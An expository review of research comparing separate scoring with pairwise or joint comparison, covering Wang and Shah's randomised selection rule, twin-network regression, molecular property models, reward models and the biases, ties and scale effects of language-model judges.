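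Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that this wastes information even under the worst possible distortion. They assume only that a reviewer gives better items higher scores. The scale can otherwise be shifted, stretched or bent in any unknown way. (Nihar Shah also led the Mechanical Turk research.)

In the simplest case, two reviewers split two papers at random, one each. The rankings are useless because nobody has compared the two papers. Choosing the paper with the higher score can also fail. If the first reviewer reports true quality, between 0 and 1, and the second adds 1 to it, the second reviewer's paper always wins. Because the assignment is random, that paper is the better one only half the time.

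No other fixed rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss, because any rule that sometimes picks the paper with the lower score will be wrong at least half the time if both reviewers are accurate and report exactly the scores that lead it to do so.

Wang and Shah's solution is to choose at random, but with odds that depend on the gap. If the scores differ by *x*, their rule picks the higher-scoring paper with probability

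(1 + *w*(*x*))/2,

where *w* is any function that rises with *x* and stays between 0 and 1, such as *x*/(1 + *x*). Suppose the papers have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the second reviewer adds 1 as before.

- If the generous reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 1.9 and 0.4. The gap is 1.5, and the rule picks the better paper with probability 0.8.
- If the generous reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.9 and 1.4. The gap is 0.5 in the wrong direction, and the rule picks the better paper with probability 0.33.

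The two cases are equally likely, so the rule is right about 57 per cent of the time. Generosity and quality add up when the generous reviewer has the better paper, and partly offset each other otherwise. The better paper therefore either scores higher in both assignments or wins by more in one than it loses by in the other. The same guarantee holds if random noise affects the scores, provided the noise has the same distribution for every reviewer and paper.

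The method resembles a solution Thomas Cover proposed to a puzzle about two unknown numbers. A player sees one of them, chosen at random, and must guess whether it is the larger. The player can pick a random threshold and guess "larger" if the number is above it. If the threshold falls between the two numbers, the guess is always right. Otherwise it is right half the time, so the overall chance is above 50 per cent.

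The improvement can be very small. If the second reviewer adds 10 instead of 1, the rule in the example is right 50.2 per cent of the time. The rule also does worse than choosing the higher score when both reviewers are accurate. In a simulation with randomly chosen qualities, it was then right about 61 per cent of the time, whereas choosing the higher score would always have been right. When one reviewer added a full point, the rule was right about 55 per cent of the time and choosing the higher score was right 50 per cent of the time.

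Adding more raters doesn't solve the problem alone. Website developers often show each of two designs to a different group of users and compare the average ratings. Wang and Shah construct a case in which one extreme rater decides which average is higher, so the result is no better than a coin toss however many other people take part. Comparing medians can fail too. They instead pair the raters across the two groups, apply the randomised rule to each pair, and take a majority vote.

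The method extends to longer lists, where each reviewer scores two of the items. It starts with an order that agrees with every reviewer's ranking, then uses the sizes of the scores to decide whether to swap neighbouring items whose order the rankings leave undecided. If every possible order is equally likely beforehand, this recovers the complete true order more often than any method that uses the rankings alone. In simulations, the benefit shrank as the list grew, because the method makes only small changes to the starting order.

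These results are compatible with the Mechanical Turk experiments because Wang and Shah derive their rankings from the scores instead of collecting them separately. By the data-processing inequality, the scores can't contain less information than those rankings. Wang and Shah explicitly exclude quick crowdsourcing tasks, where people's scores may contradict their direct comparisons. Their proof is a reason to keep scores after collecting them, but it isn't an argument against asking one reviewer to read both papers, which would give the right answer every time in their noiseless model.

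## The same model trained both ways

On Mechanical Turk, some workers gave numbers and others made comparisons, so chance differences between the two groups affected the results. Researchers have more control over neural networks, because they can train the same network twice on the same data, once with one option at a time and once with two or more together. It is still hard to change only the input, because a model that takes two options often also gets more training examples, a different output layer or a different loss.

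### Learning differences between numbers

The simplest case is predicting a number, such as the strength of a concrete mix. An ordinary network takes one mix, *x*, and predicts its strength, *y*. In *twin neural network regression*, the network takes two mixes and predicts the difference:

*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *y*₁ − *y*₂.

This idea is also known as pairwise difference learning. According to *Inverting Non-Injective Functions with Twin Neural Network Regression* (Wetzel, 2026), two groups introduced it independently in 2020, and a third applied it to decision trees in 2021.

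Training starts by pairing every example with every other. A dataset of *n* examples gives about *n*² ordered pairs, so 1,000 concrete mixes become about a million training pairs built from the same 1,000 measurements.

To predict the strength of a new mix, the developer compares it with mixes of known strength, called anchors. Suppose mixes A, B and C have strengths of 30, 40 and 50, and the network predicts that the new mix is 14 stronger than A, 3 stronger than B and 8 weaker than C. The three estimates are 44, 43 and 42, which average 43. In practice, the developer usually averages over the whole training set.

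True differences add up to zero around any loop:

*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂) + *F*(*x*₂, *x*₃) + *F*(*x*₃, *x*₁) = 0.

The network's predicted differences may not sum to zero around a loop. If it predicts that A is 10 weaker than B, the loop from the new mix to A, then to B and back gives 14 − 10 − 3 = 1. This sum is the curl from HodgeRank, and here a nonzero value must be an error, because every mix has a single strength. A developer can take a large loop sum as a sign that the predictions are unreliable, and the check needs no labels.

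Separate scores could therefore represent the right answer perfectly in all these problems. If the twin network does better, it must be learning more from the data or averaging out more of its errors.

### Two molecules at a time

Drug developers often want to know whether changing a molecule will make it more soluble or less toxic. In *DeepDelta*, Fralish, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a network called ChemProp to predict such changes in two ways. The standard version predicts a property of one molecule at a time, and the researchers subtracted one prediction from the other. The paired version, DeepDelta, encodes each molecule separately, joins the two encodings end to end, and uses the joined encoding to predict the difference in the property. The researchers split the molecules into training and test groups before pairing them, so no test molecule appeared in a training pair.

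The table shows the correlation between predicted and true differences on ten datasets.

| Property | Molecules | One at a time | Paired | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbound fraction in the brain | 253 | 0.48 | 0.70 | +0.22 |
| Renal clearance | 636 | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Hydration energy | 642 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Microsomal clearance | 731 | 0.45 | 0.47 | +0.02 |
| Damage to red blood cells | 828 | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
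| Hepatic clearance | 881 | 0.43 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Passage through gut cells | 910 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Solubility in water | 1,128 | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| Volume of distribution | 1,130 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Half-life | 1,321 | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.03 |

The median correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.72, but this overstates the improvement on most datasets. With ten datasets, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth values, which for ChemProp are far apart, at 0.51 and 0.70. The average gain over the baselines, which also included a random forest (an average of many decision trees), was only 0.04. Against ChemProp alone it was about 0.03, and two thirds of that came from the brain dataset, the smallest of the ten. Across the other nine, the average gain was about 0.01.

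DeepDelta did significantly worse than both baselines on hepatic clearance, which measures how fast the liver removes a drug. None of the models predicted clearance well, and Fralish and colleagues suggest that a molecule's structure alone may not contain enough information to predict it.

The paired network had to learn from examples that a molecule doesn't differ from itself and that swapping two molecules reverses the sign of their difference, and it mostly did. Predictions for swapped pairs had an average correlation of −0.95, and the average loop error was less than a quarter of the average prediction error. Datasets with larger loop errors also had larger prediction errors.

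DeepDelta was the most accurate model on the 10% of pairs with the largest true differences and the least accurate on the 10% with the smallest. This is a drawback when choosing between two close options. The researchers suspect that small differences had too little influence on the training loss, though many of these differences were within the experimental noise.

In *Finding the most potent compounds using active learning on molecular pairs*, Fralish and Reker (2024) applied the same approach to a search problem. They used 99 datasets, each with many molecules tested against one drug target. Each model started with the results for two random molecules and chose one more molecule in each round to see its result. The standard model chose the molecule with the highest predicted potency. The paired model, ActiveDelta, compared every candidate with the best molecule found so far and chose the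 one with the largest predicted improvement.

After 100 rounds, paired ChemProp had found 61 per cent of the most potent tenth of molecules, compared with 45 per cent for standard ChemProp. It was behind for roughly the first 35 rounds, when there were few molecules to pair. Pairing made much less difference with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees (62 against 59 per cent). Paired ChemProp was not significantly better than standard XGBoost. On such small datasets, pairing mainly helped ChemProp, a neural network, catch up with XGBoost, which already worked well with little data.

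### Comparing, extra pairs and averaging

The paired models in these experiments have two advantages besides the comparison itself. They train on many more examples, and a developer can average their predictions over many anchors. Wetzel tried to separate the three effects in *How to get the most out of Twinned Regression Methods* (2023), using the same network design on nine datasets. The table gives the prediction error on five of the datasets, so lower is better.

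| Dataset | One ordinary network | Average of 32 ordinary networks | Twin, one anchor | Twin, all anchors | Average of 32 twins, all anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Concrete strength | 5.38 | 4.98 | 4.96 | 4.54 | 4.28 |
| Noise-free formula | 0.0076 | 0.0071 | 0.0106 | 0.0053 | 0.0028 |
| Red wine quality | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
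| Bioconcentration | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The source of the twin network's gain depends on the dataset. With one anchor, the network makes a single prediction, like an ordinary network, so it gets no benefit from averaging. On energy efficiency, this version already reduced the error by 28 per cent, and averaging over all anchors added little. On the noise-free formula, it was worse than the ordinary network, and the whole improvement came from averaging.

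Averaging doesn't explain everything, because 32 twin networks beat 32 ordinary networks on seven of the nine datasets. The exceptions were red wine quality and bioconcentration.

Wetzel also varied the number of training pairs. On the same seven datasets, more pairs reduced the error, but 8 to 16 pairs per example worked about as well as using every possible pair. On the wine and bioconcentration data, extra pairs made the predictions worse. Wetzel concludes that learning differences usually helps in itself, especially when the answer is a smooth function of continuous measurements. He admits that this only partly explains why the method works.

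The choice of pairs also affects the error. *Similarity-Quantized Relative Difference Learning for Improved Molecular Activity Prediction* (2025) argues against pairing indiscriminately and trains only on pairs of similar molecules. When Wetzel restricted training and prediction to near neighbours, the error on the noise-free formula fell by a further 57 per cent, but it rose by about 1 per cent on two other datasets.

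Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, train a model to judge whether two examples belong to the same class. To classify a new example, they compare it with every training example and average the results. They tested this on 99 small datasets with seven types of classifier. Accuracy, measured by an F1 score from 0 to 1, rose from 0.743 to 0.799 for a single randomised tree. It rose less for a random forest, which already averages many trees (0.793 to 0.807), and for gradient boosting (0.784 to 0.790). We would expect this pattern if much of the benefit comes from averaging.

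*Efficient Pairwise Difference Learning* (Georges, Belaid and Rodrigues, 2026) studied how many pairs this method needs, using nearly 200 datasets. With decision trees and the best pair encoding it tested, the F1 score was 0.810 with all the ordered pairs and stayed the same when the mirror image of every pair was dropped. The running time fell from 81 minutes to 44. Two examples belong to the same class in either order, so the dropped pairs added no information.

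A second test, on 80 datasets, did remove information. Georges and colleagues discarded half of the examples before pairing, which left about a quarter of the pairs, and the F1 score fell from 0.838 to 0.811. When they kept every example but discarded three quarters of the pairs, the score fell only to 0.825. Discarding half of the pairs had no effect. The gaps are small, but they suggest that many pairs can't make up for a lack of labelled examples. Pairing can also lower a classifier's score. Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, scored 0.727 alone and at most 0.691 with pairs.

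### Reward models for images and video

Similar experiments exist for reward models. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) needed one to detect badly drawn cars in videos from *ReinDriveGen*, their system for generating driving scenes, including rare events. They made the preference labels without annotators. Their video generator follows a sequence of guide images, and the cars look worse when it gets fewer of them. The researchers generated each scene with a guide image for every frame, every second frame and every fourth frame. They then paired images of the same car in the same frame and labelled the one with more guidance as better.

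Both reward models used the same frozen image network to encode each car. The separate scorer turned one encoding into a score. The comparison model joined two encodings in both orders, computed a number for each order, and used half the difference to calculate a probability. Swapping the images therefore could not change which one it chose. The comparison model chose the better image in 95 per cent of test pairs, and the separate scorer did so in 91 per cent.

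Unlike most reward models, the separate scorer had a final layer that restricted every score to between 0 and 1. The researchers put the difference between two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. Because that difference could be at most 1, the model could never give an option more than a 73 per cent chance of being the better one. The loss kept pushing scores towards 0 and 1 even on pairs the model already ranked correctly, which could make it harder to represent three levels of quality. An unrestricted score might have closed some of the four-point gap.

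Zhang and colleagues also trained the video generator for 200 steps with each reward. They show pictures in which the cars look better after training with the comparison model, but they don't report a numerical score for this test.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared separate and joint scoring for reward models that judge answers about images and videos in *You Only Judge Once*. They trained both versions on the same 73,000 preference examples. With Molmo2, a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 54.0 per cent for separate scoring and 64.8 per cent for joint scoring. With Qwen3-VL, a model of the same size, the averages were closer, at 63.0 and 65.1 per cent, and separate scoring was better on three of the six benchmarks.

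Joint scoring allowed only partial comparison here, because these models process text from left to right. Each answer's encoding can use the answers before it but not those after it, so the model scores the first answer without information about the others. The training loss also differed for examples with more than two answers, because joint scoring was trained to pick the best of the whole set while separate scoring was trained on pairs.

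Showing a judge both answers can help even without training. In the MENLO study of native-sounding chatbots, Whitehouse and colleagues gave untrained judges either one answer or both to grade. Seeing both improved the judges' accuracy at predicting human preferences by up to 18 percentage points. Adding three graded examples to the single-answer prompt helped little, and judges given that prompt were still about 15 points less accurate on average than judges who saw both answers. The gap may be partly because the human raters had also seen both answers together when they graded them.

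### Eight versions of one language model

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on decisions that AI agents make, such as which software tool to use. They trained all eight versions from the same 2-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base.

Three versions put all the candidates in one prompt, labelled A, B, C and so on. Two of these, one trained and one untrained, score each candidate by how strongly the model predicts its letter as the next word. The third adds a layer that matches an encoding of the question to an encoding of each candidate. Four other versions give each candidate its own prompt. One of these is untrained and scores a candidate by the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the candidate is correct. The other three learn a score, using different output layers. The last version, Candidate Attention, encodes the candidates separately and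 then mixes them in a further layer.

The researchers trained six of the versions on about 115,000 examples of classification, question answering and similar tasks. They then tested all eight on five benchmarks that were not in the training data. The table gives the accuracy of the best trained version of each type on most of the tasks.

| Task | Separate | Candidate Attention | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
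| MetaTool: choose a tool for a situation | 82.3% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| MetaTool: choose among similar tools | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| BFCL: choose a function | 91.1% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| BFCL: can the functions handle the request? | 60.9% | 59.5% | 75.9% |
| Mind2Web: choose among 16 web page elements | 23.2% | 21.2% | 26.3% |
| Mind2Web: choose among 64 web page elements | 16.4% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
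| Open-Jev: choose an action | 62.6% | 62.2% | 41.6% |
| Open-Jev: yes or no | 69.6% | 69.2% | 72.0% |
| Open-Jev: rate on a scale | 62.3% | 58.9% | 56.9% |

The 21-point lead for separate scoring on Open-Jev choices comes mostly from one video game, which supplies 105 of the 500 questions. Each of these questions offers the same seven actions, and the right answer is nearly always to run right and jump. The separate scorers chose that action 89.5 per cent of the time and the trained joint scorers never did, which accounts for about 19 of the 21 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the separate scorers' lasting preference for the content of that action and the joint scorers' preference for certain letters. A fixed preference happened to be right in this game, so the result is weak evidence about whether comparing candidates helps. On a geometry task with more varied answers, the best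 separate scorer led by a smaller margin, 71.1 to 61.7 per cent.

Letters also cause trouble with ratings, because D is the top grade on a four-level scale but the second highest on a five-level scale. A separate scorer reads the description of each level, so it doesn't have to learn what a letter means on each scale.

Joint scoring had its largest lead, 15 points, on the BFCL question of whether the available functions could handle a request. The right answer was "yes" only 16.5 per cent of the time. The best trained joint scorer answered "yes" to 26 per cent of requests, and the best separate scorer to 39 per cent. Li and colleagues think the difference lies mainly in where each model set its threshold for "yes", though they can't say what caused it. A model could score 83.5 per cent by always answering "no", as the untrained joint model did. The task also has no competing functions to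 compare, since the only candidates are "yes" and "no".

The joint scorers' lead of two or three points on tool and function choices could come from comparing the options, or from the output layer, because language models have been trained on many multiple-choice questions. On web pages, joint scoring led with 16 candidates and fell slightly behind with 64. The trained letter-based version did much worse with 64, at 8.5 per cent, but it had to use 40 labels that were not in its training data.

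Candidate Attention is a better test of comparison because it has the same output format as one of the separate scorers and nearly the same number of parameters. The two models scored within half a point of each other on five of seven choice tasks. Candidate Attention did two to four points better on yes-or-no questions, but mainly because it predicted "yes" less often on the larger benchmarks.

In *Seeing the Options*, Fengxin Li (2026) also found that most of the benefit of joint scoring can come from reading the request with each option rather than from comparing the options. The study used a 4-billion-parameter model to choose among up to 16 small images cut from a web page. When the model encoded each image without reading the user's request, it was right 72 to 78 per cent of the time. Including the request raised this to between 84 and 90 per cent, and putting the request and all the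 images in one prompt gave 89 to 92 per cent. Li then retrained the joint model so that it encoded each image without access to the others but could still draw on all of them when it produced its answer. Its accuracy at ranking the candidates fell by only 1.1 points on one test set and 0.4 on another.

### Learning to compare

Li and colleagues also built two tasks that require comparison. In one, the model must choose the tool with the median fee, which separate scores can't do reliably. In the other, it must choose the only tool whose function isn't repeated in different words elsewhere in the list. The questions come in pairs that differ in one candidate, and the correct answer changes from one shared candidate to another. A model succeeds on a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so a model that ranks candidates in a fixed order always fails.

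After the ordinary training, the joint scorer answered 26 per cent of the questions correctly and succeeded on 3 per cent of pairs. Random guessing would score between 14 and 33 per cent on the questions, depending on the number of candidates. The same training had raised its accuracy on MetaTool from 32 to 85 per cent. The joint scorer had all the candidates in its prompt, but apparently it could do its training tasks largely without learning how they related to each other.

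The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training examples with questions of these two kinds. The joint scorer succeeded on 99 per cent of new pairs like those in training, and on 83 per cent when the researchers also changed the range of fees, the kinds of tools and the wording. Accuracy on held-out examples of the ordinary training tasks fell slightly, from 85.9 to 85.2 per cent.

Candidate Attention did not learn to compare from the same mixture. Even when half of the training examples were comparison questions, it succeeded on an average of 9 per cent of familiar pairs and none of the altered ones. In one run, a lower learning rate for its scoring layers raised success to 79 per cent on familiar pairs but only 3 per cent on altered pairs. The mixing layer could therefore fit the training patterns without learning a rule that worked elsewhere.

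To test the mixing layer alone, the researchers stored one fixed set of encodings and trained two new scoring layers on them, one that mixed the candidates and one that didn't. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points, possibly because the encodings didn't preserve the details a later comparison would need, such as the exact fee. DeepDelta and the driving reward model also encode each option alone before comparing, but they gained from the comparison, so not every model of this type has this weakness.

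Training the joint scorer on comparison questions didn't improve its results on the agent benchmarks. When these questions made up half of its training, it scored 79.3 per cent on BFCL, down from 83.6, and 59.6 per cent on Open-Jev, down from 60.9. It also trained only half as much on ordinary tasks, which could have hidden a small benefit. Li and colleagues call their benchmark results exploratory because they had looked at the test sets earlier in the research and ran the main comparison only once.

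## Language models scoring one answer at a time

Many developers prompt a general-purpose language model to grade each answer, as in the blue sky example, instead of training a scorer. The model has to infer from the prompt alone what a score of 7 or 85 means.

### Few grades, mostly high ones

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges rated each answer alone, ten times, with some randomness in their output. The most consistent judges gave an answer its most common rating in only 70 to 80 per cent of runs, and the least consistent in 40 to 50 per cent.

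The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, since most answers look good when the judge sees no better one beside them. Preferred answers often averaged above 8 out of 10, but some of the strongest judges gave rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

Bunching produces ties. On a 1-to-5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs, scored both answers the same in 42.5 per cent and scored the preferred answer lower in 7.4 per cent. On a 1-to-10 scale, ties fell to 27.1 per cent, while the share of pairs ranked correctly rose by about 11 percentage points and the share ranked incorrectly rose by about 4. If the developer breaks ties at random, switching to the 1-to-10 scale raises accuracy from 71 to 75 per cent.

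A 100-point scale helps less than its size suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges assess 15,406 answers in several formats. On the 0-to-100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 different values, and at least three quarters of their scores were multiples of five. A useful measure of a scale's resolution is the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If that chance is one in seven, the scale has the same resolution as one with seven equally used levels.

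The table shows results for one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column shows how often it picked an answer that GPT-4 had rated best for that prompt. Random selection would pick such an answer 35.7 per cent of the time.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first place | Picked a best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2.0 | 78% | 50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 60% | 58.2% |
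| 0 to 100 | 7.0 | 45% | 60.7% |
| Every pair compared once | 13.8 | 5% | 54.4% |

Comparing every pair almost eliminated ties but led to worse choices than scoring each answer from 0 to 100. Gondara and colleagues attribute the worse choices at least partly to position bias, because the prompt always presented the answers in their listed order.

The choice of format may matter less when a developer is selecting training data. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned small models on answers selected using each format. These models generally did better than models trained on randomly chosen answers, but no format was consistently better than another, even though the selected data differed greatly. When only a tenth of the prompts were kept, pairs of selections overlapped by about 2 per cent on average.

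Model judges also tend to give higher grades than people do. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open models graded how relevant passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. They graded 45 to 67 per cent of passages higher than human assessors had, and only 5 to 12 per cent lower. The models' probabilities did not help identify these errors, because on average a model assigned at least 87 per cent probability to the grade it chose, even when it had wrongly classed a passage as relevant or irrelevant.

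A detailed rubric doesn't necessarily make judges use the whole scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when the human grade was one level higher, the judges' grades were only 0.29 to 0.44 levels higher on average. Noise in the human grades explains part of this, but the grades of a judge as noisy as one human rater would still have risen by more than half a level.

### The same answer on a different scale

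The range of the scale can change the grade too. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical ranges, then converted all the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the average converted score was 97.4 when the original range was 0 to 5, 93.3 when it was 0 to 100, and 88.3 when it was 0.3 to 0.7.

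The judge seems biased towards certain numbers. Across several benchmarks, it gave 5 out of 5 in 78.9 per cent of cases. When the range was 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80 on a 100-point scale. Stronger judges' scores generally changed less when the range changed. Moving from a range of 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 shifted 12.7 per cent of GPT-5.4's converted scores by more than ten points, compared with 99.1 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

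Shifting every candidate's score by the same amount doesn't change which answer best-of-n selection picks, but it causes errors when a developer compares scores from two prompts or applies a fixed pass mark.

### Agreement about questions, not answers

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted reference scores across a whole dataset. A high correlation can be misleading, because a judge can raise it just by giving lower scores to all the answers to hard questions.

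Suppose there are two questions with two answers each:

| Answer | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, first answer | 0.9 | 85 |
| Easy question, second answer | 0.8 | 90 |
| Hard question, first answer | 0.4 | 45 |
| Hard question, second answer | 0.3 | 50 |

The overall correlation is 0.95, yet the judge gives the worse answer a higher score on both questions. What matters for best-of-n selection is the *within-prompt* correlation, which a developer can calculate by subtracting each question's average from its scores and correlating the differences. Here it is −1.

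Landesberg measured both correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from closely related Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer alone from 0 to 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores and 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores.

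The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. For 99 per cent of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score. Ties were far more common than in Gondara and colleagues' study, perhaps because answers from related models are harder to tell apart.

Landesberg's main measure is *recovery*, the share of the possible gain from best-of-n selection that the judge achieves:

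recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick).

If a random pick averages 0.70, the best answer averages 0.90 and the judge's pick averages 0.74, recovery is 20 per cent, because the judge's pick gains 0.04 of a possible 0.20. Recovery in the main test was 21.0 per cent. The judge found the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, not much more often than a random pick from four answers would.

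In an idealised case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, *r*. Suppose that quality and scores both follow bell curves, with no ties, and that both are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer with score *S* then has an expected quality of *r* × *S*, so picking the highest score gives *r* times the quality of a perfect pick. A correlation of 0.27 would give 27 per cent recovery. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and other departures from the ideal case.

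Limiting a judge to 20 possible scores does little harm in itself. Landesberg calculated that, with the judge's underlying noise held fixed, recovery would be 57.6 per cent for continuous scores, 54.9 per cent for 20 levels and 40.8 per cent for 5. GPT-5 had about 20 levels, but it gave most answers to the same prompt the same score.

The choice of candidates also affects how good a judge looks. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt's candidates raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 per cent, although the judge was no better at separating the original four answers.

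Some statistics also make ties look less harmful than they are. Gondara and colleagues give the example of three answers whose true order is A, B, C, and a judge that accepts A and B but rejects C. The version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties is about 0.82 for this judge, but a developer who relies on the judge will pick A only half the time.

### Asking the same judge to compare

Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly to find out whether it could tell the tied answers apart. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores were tied but the reference scores were not. GPT-5 named a winner in nearly all of them and was right 78.5 per cent of the time, so it could detect many differences that its separate scores did not show.

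These recovery figures are for choosing between two answers, which is easier than choosing among four. The set also included 500 easy pairs, each with one deliberately unhelpful answer, and these pairs raised recovery somewhat.

Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a small test with four answers per prompt. One version compared all six pairs, and another compared only four of them so that it processed about as much text as separate scoring. The table gives recovery.

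| Judge | Prompts | Four separate scores | All six pairs | Four of the six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all six pairs used more than twice as much text as separate scoring and still did worse, so a tight budget can't explain this result. Landesberg concludes that comparison helps only when the verdicts are accurate enough. A wrong verdict always favours the worse answer, while choosing randomly between tied answers is right half the time.

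Errors also matter more with four candidates, because the best answer has to win three comparisons. In the 7,000-pair test, GPT-5 was right 66.3 per cent of the time when the quality gap was small. At that rate, if its errors were independent, the best of four similar answers would win all three comparisons only 29 per cent of the time. Counting wins also discards information about how much better one answer is than another, which separate scores can retain.

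Separate scoring left less room for improvement in the GPT-5 test too. Its recovery in that test was 79.8 per cent, nearly four times the figure from the main benchmark, so ties probably did little harm.

The samples are too small to be conclusive. Using four comparisons gave slightly better results than using all six, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts suggested the opposite. Ranking four answers by the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 per cent, but almost none of those prompts had results for all six pairs.

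A better judge can improve separate scoring as much as a change of method can. Landesberg had five models score each answer alone, using the same sample of 500 prompts. GPT-5.2 reached a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4 per cent. Recovery was 47.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.6 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Weak judges may not compare reliably either. Yu and colleagues had their four small models choose the more relevant of two passages, then swapped the order of the passages and repeated the test. The models changed their choice in 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85 to 93 per cent of cases.

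### Better grades from seeing two answers

Seeing a second answer can also improve the grades a judge gives. The MENLO study of native-sounding chatbots tests this directly, because its judges graded each answer from 1 to 5 whether they saw one answer or two. Whitehouse and colleagues compared these grades with human grades using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to all five grades, so a judge can't do well by always choosing the most common one.

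GPT-4o scored 26.0 when it saw one answer, 29.6 when it also saw three graded examples, and 37.6 when it saw both answers without any examples. All eight judges improved by 6 to 12 points when they saw both answers. The second answer came without a grade, so the judges gained from having something to compare with.

A rubric describing each grade in detail raised macro-F1 on average by 4.3 points when the judge saw one answer and by about 1 point when it saw two. This resembles Hsee's experiment with CD players, in which information about the range of distortion mattered most to people who saw one player alone. But even with a rubric, judges that saw one answer averaged a macro-F1 of about 27, compared with about 35 for judges that saw two answers and no rubric.

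The three graded examples helped the judges choose the right grades, raising macro-F1 by about 4 points on average, but they barely helped the judges put the answers in the right order. Accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred rose by only 0.2 points.

### Order and placement

A model that scores each option separately can therefore put the options in the wrong order, or in a sensible order but at the wrong points on the scale. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested which of these failures explains the apparent advantage of comparison in reviewing research papers.

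The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini only the titles and abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In one condition, the model rated each paper alone from 1 to 10. In another, it compared 1,160 random pairs, and the researchers converted the results to scores with Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts both players' ratings after each game.

| Measure | Separate ratings | Elo scores from comparisons |
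|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human reviewers | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Average score minus reviewers' average | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| Weak papers scored below the pass mark | 4.3% | 66.4% |

A paper counts as weak here if its reviewers' average score was below 6, the pass mark. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well, but 97 per cent of the separate ratings were between 6 and 8, so almost every paper passed. All three reviewers gave one paper a 1, and the model gave it a 7.

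Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, with a new pass mark for each method. They set each pass mark to reject about 59.5 per cent of papers, the share of non-withdrawn papers that reviewers had scored below 6. Changing the pass mark doesn't change the order of any two papers.

They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With the new cut-offs, kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for separate ratings and from 0.076 to 0.079 for Elo, the comparison method. Separate ratings then had slightly higher agreement than Elo and used about a quarter as many model calls.

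Part of Elo's original advantage came from rescaling, not from comparing papers. The researchers had stretched the Elo scores so that the lowest became 1 and the highest became 10, which moved the average towards the middle, but they had not stretched the separate ratings.

In practice, a developer would have to estimate the right share to reject. The new cut-off also does not break ties. The model gave only five different ratings to the 232 papers, and 87 papers shared the highest one. About 61 per cent of those 87 deserved to pass, compared with 40 per cent of the whole set, so a developer could use the ratings to find a promising group but not the best paper in it. Elo ranked the papers within the top group, but only 55 per cent of its top 20 deserved to pass.

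Neither method was good enough to make decisions, since both were less accurate on the full set of submissions than rejecting every paper. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, older model, and the other two models in the study ranked the papers less accurately.

Correcting the scale of a judge's scores can't fix a wrong ranking, because any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same answer on top. When Landesberg applied such a correction to five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23 per cent on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

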